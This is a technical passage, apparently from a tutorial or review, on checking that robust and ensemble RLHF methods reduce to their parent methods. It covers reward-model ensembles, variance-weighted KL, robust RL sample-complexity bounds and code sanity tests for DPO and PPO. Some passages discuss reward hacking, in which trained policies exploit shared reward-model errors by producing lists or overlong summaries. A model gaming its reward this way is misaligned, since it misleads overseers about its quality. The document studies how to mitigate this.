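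Hahami and colleagues anticipate the problem. They set the two coefficients equal only for simplicity, and write that the two "play distinct roles and need not coincide". The opponent's coefficient can instead be $c\beta$, for a separate number $c$. With the KL weight fixed at 0.1, raising $c$ from 1 to 100 lifts the score in the example from $-0.84$ to 0.57 without changing the KL penalty. The addition then switches off as $c$ approaches infinity, and the parent is RLHF on the mean score with the same KL weight. This answers the objection, but $c$ now needs tuning, as $\lambda$ did.

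### When the reward models agree

The opening example showed that the variance penalty vanishes when the reward models agree. The other rules also match a single reward model in this trivial case. If every model gives an answer the score $r$, the mean and the minimum are both $r$, and the exact formula also gives $r$ at every $\beta$, because $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=e^{-r/\beta}$.

The match holds whether the models are right or wrong. Adding the same error $b$ to every model's score raises the result of every rule by $b$, even if the models otherwise disagree, so no choice of $\lambda$ or $\beta$ removes a shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. An ensemble whose members share a bias still converges, but to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

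Such errors are common in practice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models made from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

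Building the reward models on different starting models helped. In a summarization task, an ensemble of five such reward models beat the untuned policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models built on the same starting model and 85.3% for a single one. The choice between mean, median and more cautious rules for combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

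But even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training on the ensemble's mean score, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Policies trained on individual members changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards unusual answers, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

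These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who reported that cautious rules practically eliminated the problem in choosing the best of many answers. Coste and colleagues took their labels from another reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments for the dialogue and summary-quality tasks. As an evaluator, a large reward model trained on the same human judgments as the ensemble detected less damage than a separate language model did, probably because it shared some of the ensemble's errors. Testing whether an ensemble agrees because it is right therefore requires an evaluator with different training data.

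### How much do identically trained models differ?

Reward models can disagree even when they are trained on the same data with the same settings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten such models, which gave widely different scores to one answer that correctly named the creators of Superman. A method that matches its parent only when reward models agree may therefore rarely match it in practice.

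However, the spread in scores for a single answer can exaggerate how much the models disagree. Part of the spread may come from each model shifting all its scores for a prompt up or down by the same amount, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Comparing the ten models' score differences between two answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

These arbitrary shifts are especially harmful when the ensemble uses the minimum of its members' scores. If one of five models scores every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, its score will usually be the minimum for every answer, and the other four will have no influence. The ensemble then behaves like a single reward model, even though its members may disagree about which answer is best.

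To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to reward-model training that should pull the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Their printed formula adds $\eta$ times the squared sum to an objective that training maximizes, which would push the sum away from zero, so the term needs a minus sign. The error is probably only in the text, since training with the wrong sign would make the scores grow without limit. Setting $\eta=0$ removes the term, so finding the error requires a test at a positive $\eta$. For example, raising a pair's scores from 1 and $-1$ to 11 and 9 leaves their difference unchanged and should lower the objective, but the printed formula raises it.

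### Weighting the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement among reward models in another way. They leave the reward alone and multiply the KL penalty by the variance, so that the policy moves less where the reward is uncertain. For an answer with mean score $\hat R$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the objectives are

$$\text{parent: }\;\hat R-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \text{new method: }\;\hat R-\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

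The new method matches its parent when the variance is 1 for every answer. When the reward models agree completely, the variance is 0 and the KL penalty disappears. This is sensible if the models are right, but if they all overrate lists by the same amount, it removes the parent's remaining protection against that error. The variance penalty on the reward would at least have left the KL penalty in place.

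Equal variances are the natural case for comparing the methods, and an earlier paper, *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), tested this case approximately. It simulated a related version that limits how far the policy may move, with the limit scaled so that the two methods coincide when all variances are equal. With variances between 3 and 100, the standard deviation of the policy's return was 0.04 for the new method and 0.13 for its parent. With variances between 70 and 100, it was 0.12 and 0.14, so the gap nearly closes as the variances become similar, as expected.

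The later experiments with language models lack this scaling, which makes their results harder to interpret. In most of them, a language model gave each text a range of scores, and Banerjee and colleagues calculated the variance from the range's width. A range from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so the KL penalty for that text is 33 times as strong as the parent's. For Mistral-7B with one of the raters, the new method reduced the chance of scoring below the reference policy from 36% to 7%, with almost the same average score. This improvement may have come from accounting for uncertainty or from a stronger KL penalty. A better parent would use a constant KL weight equal to the average variance.

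Banerjee and colleagues also narrowed the rating scale, and the new method's advantage shrank. The parent's results had 4.5 times the variance of the new method's on a scale from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The team attributes this to the smaller differences in variance between texts. But a range from 4 to 6 has a variance of only 0.33, so the KL penalty also went from much stronger than the parent's to weaker, which would produce the same trend.

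A match at equal variances also hides an error in the theory. Both papers give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}\Big).$$

With a constant variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives the usual RLHF optimum with $\beta\sigma^2$ in place of $\beta$, so it passes the reduction check. But it is wrong when the variances differ. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, their variances are 1 and 4, and $\beta=1$. The formula splits the probability evenly if both rewards are 0, but gives the first answer 90% if both are 3. Adding 3 to every reward can't change which policy is best, because it adds 3 to the objective for every policy. Maximizing the objective directly gives the first answer 74% in both cases.

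The correct solution subtracts a constant from the reward before dividing by the variance, so that the probabilities sum to one. This constant cancels only when all variances are equal. Adding the same number to every reward is therefore a better test here than switching the addition off.

### Protecting the sign of an update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model. Its parent method, Dr. GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and calculates each answer's *advantage* $A_j$ by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

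A typical reward model computes a list of features $h_j$ for each answer and then takes a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues ask how far the weights would have to move to flip the sign of the advantage. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, the distance is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},\qquad\text{and the new method replaces } A_j \text{ with }\;\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j .$$

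This is the worst advantage that any weights within distance $\varepsilon$ could give. For example, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2 has $\Delta_j=0.25$. Its worst-case advantage is 0.3 with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $-0.5$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

When $\varepsilon=0$, every advantage keeps its original value. Ono and colleagues write that this recovers "standard GRPO", but the parent method is more precisely Dr. GRPO, because the original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

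They also consider a Bayesian version, in which the weights have a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The advantage is a weighted sum, so its average over this distribution is $A_j$, however wide the distribution is. Replacing each advantage with its average therefore recovers the parent method, Dr. GRPO, exactly, even if the uncertainty is calculated correctly. To change the training, the method has to use something other than the average, such as the worst case or the probability that the sign is wrong. If the advantage has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that probability is 16%.

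In practice, the user chooses a quantile, and the program sets $\varepsilon$ to that quantile of the distances $\Delta_j$ in each batch. Setting the quantile to 0 does not switch the method off, because $\varepsilon$ then equals the smallest distance in the batch. With distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the program would multiply the four advantages by 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. To recover the parent method, a programmer has to set $\varepsilon$ itself to 0.

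Ono and colleagues tried quantiles from 0.1 to 0.5 on a summarization task. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, judged by a larger reward model and averaged over three seeds.

| Quantile | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (Dr. GRPO) | 21.0% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 53.6% |

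The addition greatly helps the Pythia model and harms the Qwen model, but at a quantile of 0.1 both score within a point of the parent, as expected if the methods match at $\varepsilon=0$. The evidence is weaker for Pythia, where results at 0.1 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds. When Ono and colleagues gave Pythia's reward model more training data, single runs at a quantile of 0.1 differed from the parent by 11 to 12 points, some above and some below.

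The same experiments included an ensemble penalty based on the work of Coste and colleagues. On the Pythia task, it won only 6.1% of comparisons, while Dr. GRPO with one reward model won 21.0%. The ensemble had three smaller reward models, but three full-sized ones won only 5.9%, so size does not explain the result. Ono and colleagues describe the penalty as a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance. Both versions reduce to the mean at $\lambda=0$, but multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the standard deviation 10 times larger and the variance 100 times larger. Running the ensemble with $\lambda=0$ would show whether the low score came from the penalty or from training on the mean of these three models.

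## Checking that the performance guarantee matches too

A robust planner with a radius of zero is an ordinary planner, so their formulas match. Papers on robust methods often also prove how much data the method needs, and this guarantee can fail to match even when the formulas do. It usually concerns *sample complexity*, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* as the smallest number of samples that keeps the error below a chosen threshold with high probability.

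### How many samples ordinary learning needs

Suppose a simulator can draw the next state for any state and action. A learner draws $N$ samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and plans with the estimated model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best value in every state, the learner needs about

$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

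ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better by more than such factors. With $\gamma=0.99$, values can reach 100, and an accuracy of 1 takes about $10^6$ samples per pair.

The exponent 3 depends on a careful proof. Each estimate of the next state's average value could be wrong by about $100/\sqrt N$, and errors build up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ steps. Adding the worst case at every step gives $10^4/\sqrt N$, so the proof would require $10^8$ samples. But the value can't vary that much at every step. Accounting for this lowers the bound on the total error to about $10^3/\sqrt N$ for the same algorithm, so $10^6$ samples are enough.

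### Why the robust bound should approach the ordinary one

An opponent now chooses the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair, within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the simulator's. For example, a machine earns 1 per step and, in the simulator, has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, its value depends on $\delta$ as follows.

| Radius $\delta$ | Worst breakdown probability | Guaranteed value |
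|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.3 |
| 0.0001 | 1.14% | 46.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 27.2 |
| 1 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 4.61 or more | 100% | 1 |

The guaranteed value approaches the ordinary one smoothly. In general, a policy's robust value is never above its ordinary value, and Pinsker's inequality shows that it is lower by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}/(1-\gamma)^2$. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the ordinary optimum is therefore within

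$$\epsilon+\frac{\sqrt{\delta/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the robust optimum. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=2\times10^{-10}$, the second term is 0.1. Someone could ignore the uncertainty set, run ordinary learning, and lose at most another 0.1. The number of samples needed can't grow without limit as $\delta$ shrinks further.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, used this kind of argument to criticize earlier work. They listed five bounds for KL sets that all grow without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0. These bounds should stay finite, because ordinary learning, the $\delta = 0$ case, has a finite bound. The quantilizer's cost bound, by contrast, should grow without limit near the maximizer.

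### Four bounds for the same kind of set

One of the five came from Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*. With equal data on every state-action pair, it asks for about

$$N\approx\frac{1}{p\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\delta^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples per pair, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability. Wang, Si and colleagues removed $\delta$ from the bound for radii below $p/24$, but their best result still has $p^3(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator. With $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.01$ and an accuracy of 1, that is $10^{14}$ samples. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, lowered this to $1/(p(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, or $10^{10}$, for sets that constrain all the actions in a state jointly. This bound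 stays finite but is still 10,000 times the ordinary one, however small the radius.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, were the first to recover the ordinary rate. For $\delta$ up to 1, their bound is

$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\delta/p},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt\delta}{p},\;\frac2p\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

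As $\delta$ approaches 0, the bracket approaches 1. It stays below about 8.4 when $\delta$ is less than both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p$, so in that range the bound has the same order as the ordinary bound. Here the range ends at $\delta=10^{-4}$, where the bracket is about 2.

The table gives samples per state-action pair, again without constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning needs $10^6$.

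| Radius $\delta$ | Shi and Chi | Li, Wang and Si | Wang, Bastian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{10}$ | $1.7\times10^7$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{10}$ | $2.0\times10^6$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{10}$ | $1.1\times10^6$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^6$ |

At radius $\delta=10^{-4}$, learning to plan for the opponent takes about as many samples as ordinary learning. Continuity alone does not explain this match, because the machine's guaranteed value is 46.9 instead of 50.3, a difference larger than the accuracy of 1. The Pinsker argument allows a difference of up to 71.

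Anyone checking such a match should read the original theorems, because comparison tables often simplify them. Wang, Bastian and colleagues print Shi and Chi's bound with $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$, which would give $10^{14}$ rather than $10^{18}$ at $\delta=10^{-4}$. They also list three other bounds without $\delta$, but Wang, Si and colleagues give all three with $\delta^2$ or $\delta^4$ in the denominator.

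### Where the extra factors come from

A short calculation gives the same formula as Shi and Chi's bound and shows how a proof can lose accuracy. If $V$ is the value of the next state, the lowest average that the opponent can reach is

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

This is the exponential formula for pessimistic rewards from the previous section, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a penalty for the radius. The learner must estimate the expectation from samples.

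A simple proof bounds two quantities separately. The best $\alpha$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\delta)$, because the expression is negative beyond that point. The estimated probabilities have relative errors of up to about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, which change the logarithm by about the same amount. Multiplying the two and adding up the errors over $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\delta\,\sqrt{pN}}.$$

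Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives $1/(p(1-\gamma)^4\delta^2\epsilon^2)$.

The product is far too large because the two worst cases don't occur together. When $\alpha$ is large, $e^{-V/\alpha}$ is close to 1 in every state, so errors in the probabilities hardly affect its average. The error in the logarithm is then about the standard deviation of $V$ divided by $\alpha\sqrt N$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ cancels the $\alpha$ in the denominator and leaves the error of ordinary learning. The limit on $\alpha$ is also very loose. For the machine at $\delta=10^{-4}$, it allows values up to a million, while the best $\alpha$ is about 345.

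Wang, Bastian and colleagues avoid the problem by relating the error to the variance of the value under the opponent's worst-case probabilities. They can then add up the errors as carefully as in the proof for ordinary learning.

### What a failed match means

This kind of sample-complexity bound gives a number of samples that is enough, though fewer may do. If it doesn't approach the ordinary bound as $\delta$ goes to 0, the proof is probably loose. Robust value iteration, the algorithm that Wang, Bastian and colleagues analysed, repeatedly updates its value estimates for the worst model in the set. At $\delta=0$ it does the same calculation as ordinary value iteration, so it needs the same number of samples, whatever an earlier theorem implies.

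Showing that robust learning is harder would require a *lower bound*, a proof that no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples. Shi and Chi proved one for radii up to about $1-\gamma$, but it has the same order as the ordinary rate. At $\delta=10^{-4}$, their upper and lower bounds therefore left the true requirement between $10^6$ and $10^{18}$ samples.

A loose bound can still do harm if people use it to choose a radius. Raising $\delta$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ cuts Shi and Chi's figure by a factor of 10,000, which could lead someone to choose the larger set. That choice wouldn't save the learner any samples, and it would make the learner plan for a much more hostile environment. The machine's guaranteed value would fall from 46.9 to 27.2.

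A loose bound does break the algorithm in one case, when the designers use it to calculate a pessimism penalty. Many offline methods, including Shi and Chi's, apply such a penalty. If the error bound used to calculate it has $\delta$ in the denominator, the penalty grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The program then becomes more pessimistic as its uncertainty set gets smaller, and it does not reduce to its parent method. Substituting a very small $\delta$ into the penalty's formula would reveal this.

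A mismatch can also come from choosing the wrong parent. Wang, Si and colleagues note that plain Q-learning, which stores no model of the environment, needs about $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ samples per pair, or $10^8$ here. A robust version of it that needed $10^8$ would match its parent, even though other ordinary methods need only $10^6$. Their own robust version has a bound of $1/(p^3(1-\gamma)^5)$, or $10^{16}$, which is larger than both figures.

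### Other uncertainty sets

The shape of the uncertainty set affects the sample bound even when the ordinary problem at its centre is the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied sets based on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Their bound is

$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\delta\}\,\epsilon^2}.$$

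This bound equals the ordinary rate for every radius up to $1-\gamma$, and a lower bound of the same order shows that it is tight. At larger radii, robust learning needs fewer samples, about $10^5$ at $\delta=0.1$, because the values are easier to estimate. From any state, the opponent can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state, so the best and worst states' values differ by about 10 instead of 100.

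For sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the probabilities, Wang, Bastian and colleagues credit the same paper with the bound

$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}+\frac{\max\{\delta,\sqrt\delta\}}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2},$$

which also returns to the ordinary rate. The paper's April 2024 revision has a weaker bound, $(1+\delta)/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, which approaches $10^8$ instead of $10^6$. Chen and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that paper, now give a bound that is optimal for radii below about $(1-\gamma)^2$.

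Chi-squared sets make learning harder at larger radii. At $\delta=0.1$, the lower bound is about $10^7$, ten times the ordinary requirement. Chen and colleagues explain that the shape of a chi-squared set depends on the probabilities at its centre, so a small error in the estimated model can cause a much larger error in the worst case. Total-variation sets have nearly the same shape wherever they are centred. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each measure, so these figures don't show which set needs less data for the same protection.

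The guarantee usually quoted for contamination sets fails this check. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines these sets as containing every mixture $(1-R)\bar P+Rq$, where $\bar P$ is the original distribution, $q$ is any other distribution and $R$ sets the size of the set. At $R=0$, the set contains only $\bar P$. But the bound that Wang, Bastian and colleagues quote, $1/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2)$, or $10^{10}$, does not depend on $R$, so it stays the same at $R=0$.

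This bound comes from Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, who also proved that their robust Q-learning converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, within a constant factor. So their method matches its own parent, and the quoted figure probably reflects a loose analysis of both. The structure of the set supports this reading. The opponent always puts the share $R$ on the worst state, so the robust average is

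$$(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[V]+R\min_s V(s).$$

The samples are needed only for an ordinary average, which counts for less as $R$ grows.

### The other end of the range

A KL radius of $\log(1/p)$ or more also gives a simpler problem. The opponent can then move all the probability to the worst next state that has any chance of occurring, and robust planning becomes what Wang, Bastian and colleagues call *worst-path* reinforcement learning. Its values satisfy

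$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

With $p=0.01$, this happens at a radius of about 4.6. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, without estimating their probabilities. This takes about $1/p=100$ samples per pair, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the desired accuracy.

The low figure reflects an easier and much more cautious task. Suppose the machine's owner could choose a safe option that earns 0.1 per step forever, for a value of 10. At $\delta=0.01$ the robust planner runs the machine, which has a guaranteed value of 27.2. At $\delta=1$ it chooses the safe option, because the machine's guaranteed value is only 2.7. When $\delta$ is 4.6 or higher, it would choose the safe option whether the chance of a breakdown were 1% or 99%.

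## Testing the code with values known in advance

A derivation can show that two formulas match, but a program may implement its formula incorrectly. Tests whose correct result is known in advance can reveal some of these errors within minutes. The table lists five such tests, starting with the easiest.

| Test | Expected value | Likely causes of a different value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss before the first update | ln 2, or 0.693 | Wrong reference model, dropout left on |
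| KL between policy and reference before the first update | 0 for every token | The same, or padding or temperature handled differently in the two |
| Probability ratio on the first PPO update | 1 for every token | Altered actions, lost memory, a separate sampling engine |
| Loss and gradient of the new method and its parent on one batch, addition off | Equal | Part of the addition still on, different normalization |
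| Parameters after several steps with the same seed, addition off | Equal | Different optimizer, learning rate or random draws |

### Before the first update

The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so the DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$. A tutorial by walkinglabs explains that this is why early training logs often show a loss near 0.69. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the company's training library uses the initial policy as the reference unless the user supplies another. A first loss of 0.75 would suggest that the user supplied the wrong reference. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could also be the cause if it is on for the policy but not for the reference.

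The average loss can hide small errors. If half the margins are 0.1 and half are $-0.1$, the loss is 0.694, very close to the expected starting value of 0.693. The library also logs how often the preferred answer has the higher implied reward. When the two networks agree exactly, this figure is 0%, because every pair is a tie. A figure near 50% means their outputs differ slightly. Neither number helps detect swapped labels, since the loss starts at 0.693 whichever answer is labelled as better.

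For RLHF, the corresponding test checks whether the KL penalty starts at zero. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF program, gives an example with a three-token answer. Before the first update, the policy and the reference both give the tokens log-probabilities of $-3.32$, $-5.00$ and $-3.87$, so the differences are all zero. After one update, the differences might be $-0.33$, $-0.04$ and $0.64$.

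Padding is a common source of error here. Programs add filler tokens to short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length, and the filler must not change the positions of the real tokens. A programmer can test this separately by scoring the same answer with and without padding and checking that the log-probabilities match.

A program can also mishandle the sampling temperature. It should divide a network's raw outputs by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two possible tokens whose raw outputs differ by 1, the likelier one has a probability of 81% at a temperature of 0.7, but 73% if the programmer forgets the division. The starting KL is nonzero if the division is missing for only one of the two networks, but it stays at zero if the division is missing for both, so this test doesn't detect that error. In an informal trial, Hugging Face found that omitting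 the division made the KL rise too fast and performance deteriorate.

### The first PPO update

Much RLHF training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples a batch of answers and then makes several updates from it. For each token, PPO computes the ratio $r$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. With an advantage of $A$, the loss is

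$$-\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This removes the incentive to move the policy further than that in one batch.

On the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio should be 1. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), any other value means the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities it sampled from. For example, if a robot's controller samples an action of 1.3 but the motor accepts at most 1, the program should send 1 to the motor and store 1.3. If it stores 1 and the policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ratio is 1.41. A network with memory causes a similar error if the program doesn't restore the memory's contents from the time of sampling.

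The guide also recommends running a new program alongside a trusted one with the same seed. The programmer compares the observations, then the actions, then the values, until the first difference appears. This comparison revealed a bug in the guide's own code.

### One batch, then several steps

A programmer can compare a new method with its parent by switching the addition off and running both on the same saved batch, after the policy has moved away from the reference. For example, in Hugging Face's library, robust DPO with a flip rate of 0 should give the same loss as ordinary DPO on every pair.

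The gradients need a separate comparison. Suppose the addition multiplies the loss by a weight that equals 1 when there is nothing to correct. The loss is then unchanged, but if the weight depends on the policy and the program differentiates through it, the gradient gains an extra term.

Programs can also normalize the same values differently, because there are two conventions for computing a variance. When Hugging Face normalized nine rewards ranging from 1.2 to 2.0, the lowest became 0.05 in the software library TensorFlow, which divides by the number of rewards, and 0.14 in PyTorch, which by default divides by one less.

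Two programs with the same gradients can still update the parameters differently. Hugging Face found such a case in the Adam optimizer. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the gradient size by which it divides each update, but TensorFlow and PyTorch add it at different points in the calculation. With the usual settings, a first gradient of $g$ and a learning rate of $\alpha$, the first update has the size

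$$\text{PyTorch: }\;\frac{\alpha |g|}{|g|+\varepsilon},\qquad \text{TensorFlow: }\;\frac{\alpha |g|}{|g|+32\,\varepsilon}.$$

If the gradient $g$ and Adam's constant $\varepsilon$ are both 0.00001, the first step in PyTorch's version of Adam is 16 times as large as in TensorFlow's. The difference fades as training continues, but by then the policies have diverged. Hugging Face saved the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them for two epochs with each version.

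| After two epochs | OpenAI's program (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Ratios outside the clipping range | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

Both optimizers performed about equally well on the small GPT-2 model, so final scores might not have revealed the difference. But on the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced sharp spikes in the KL, up to 17.5 with one seed.

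### When correct programs differ in the last digits

Requiring equality down to the last bit can make a correct program fail the test. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

In language models, these tiny differences can change which word comes next. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable token, so every answer should have been the same. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

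Willison, a software developer, quotes the lab's finding that the same input can give different outputs mainly because the load on the server changes, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as many programmers believe. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up its sums. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other causes, including the type of processor and the number of processors that share a layer.

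A programmer can remove most of this variation by using one machine, a fixed batch size and operations that always add in the same order. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, from the documentation of the training library verl, includes a test that two complete PPO runs give identical reward curves. verl can't guarantee this for systems that use external tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary and requests reach the server in a different order each time.

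The programmer can tell rounding from a real error by repeating the comparison on a small network with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A difference due to rounding should shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions, while one due to a missing term stays about the same. Comparing the parameters after perhaps ten steps works best, because even rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps.

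### When one engine samples and another trains

In large-scale training, the PPO ratio often differs from 1 even when the code has no bugs. An *inference engine*, such as vLLM, generates the answers quickly, and a separate *training engine* computes the updates. The two engines load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. For a sampled token, let $q$ be its probability in the inference engine and $p$ its probability in the training engine, before any update. The ratio $k=p/q$ should be 1, and any difference from 1 is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

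Whether the ratio test detects the mismatch depends on how the program computes the ratio. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the token's current probability in the training engine, the two common choices are

$$\text{recomputation: }\; r=\frac{\pi_\theta}{p},\qquad\qquad \text{bypass: }\; r=\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=k\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}.$$

With recomputation, the program compares the training engine with itself, so the ratio on the first update is exactly 1 and the test passes no matter how much the inference engine differs from the training engine. With bypass, the first ratio is $k$, so the test shows the mismatch. A programmer who normally uses recomputation should also compute the ratio with the probabilities that the inference engine recorded.

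Researchers at ByteDance measured the effect of the mismatch by removing it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents their inference engine, VeXact, which gives exactly the same token probabilities as the training engine. It uses the same model code and fixes the order of every sum so that batch size doesn't change the results. This makes it slower than an ordinary inference engine.

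With an ordinary engine, the average mismatch was small, but $p$ and $q$ differed by a factor of almost 2.7 for a few tokens. In one answer, the inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line than to "that".

The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME competition.

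| Engine that wrote the answers | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, at its best | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the collapse | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The run with vLLM began to decline after step 280, while the run with VeXact kept improving. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the inference engine differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, although the mixture-of-experts comparison used a single seed.

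The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with PPO's clipped loss and four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other seeds and with a small Llama model.

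With recomputation, the estimated KL between the current and old policies, a usual warning sign, stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even as the reward was falling. This KL compares two policies in the training engine, so it cannot detect a difference between the engines.

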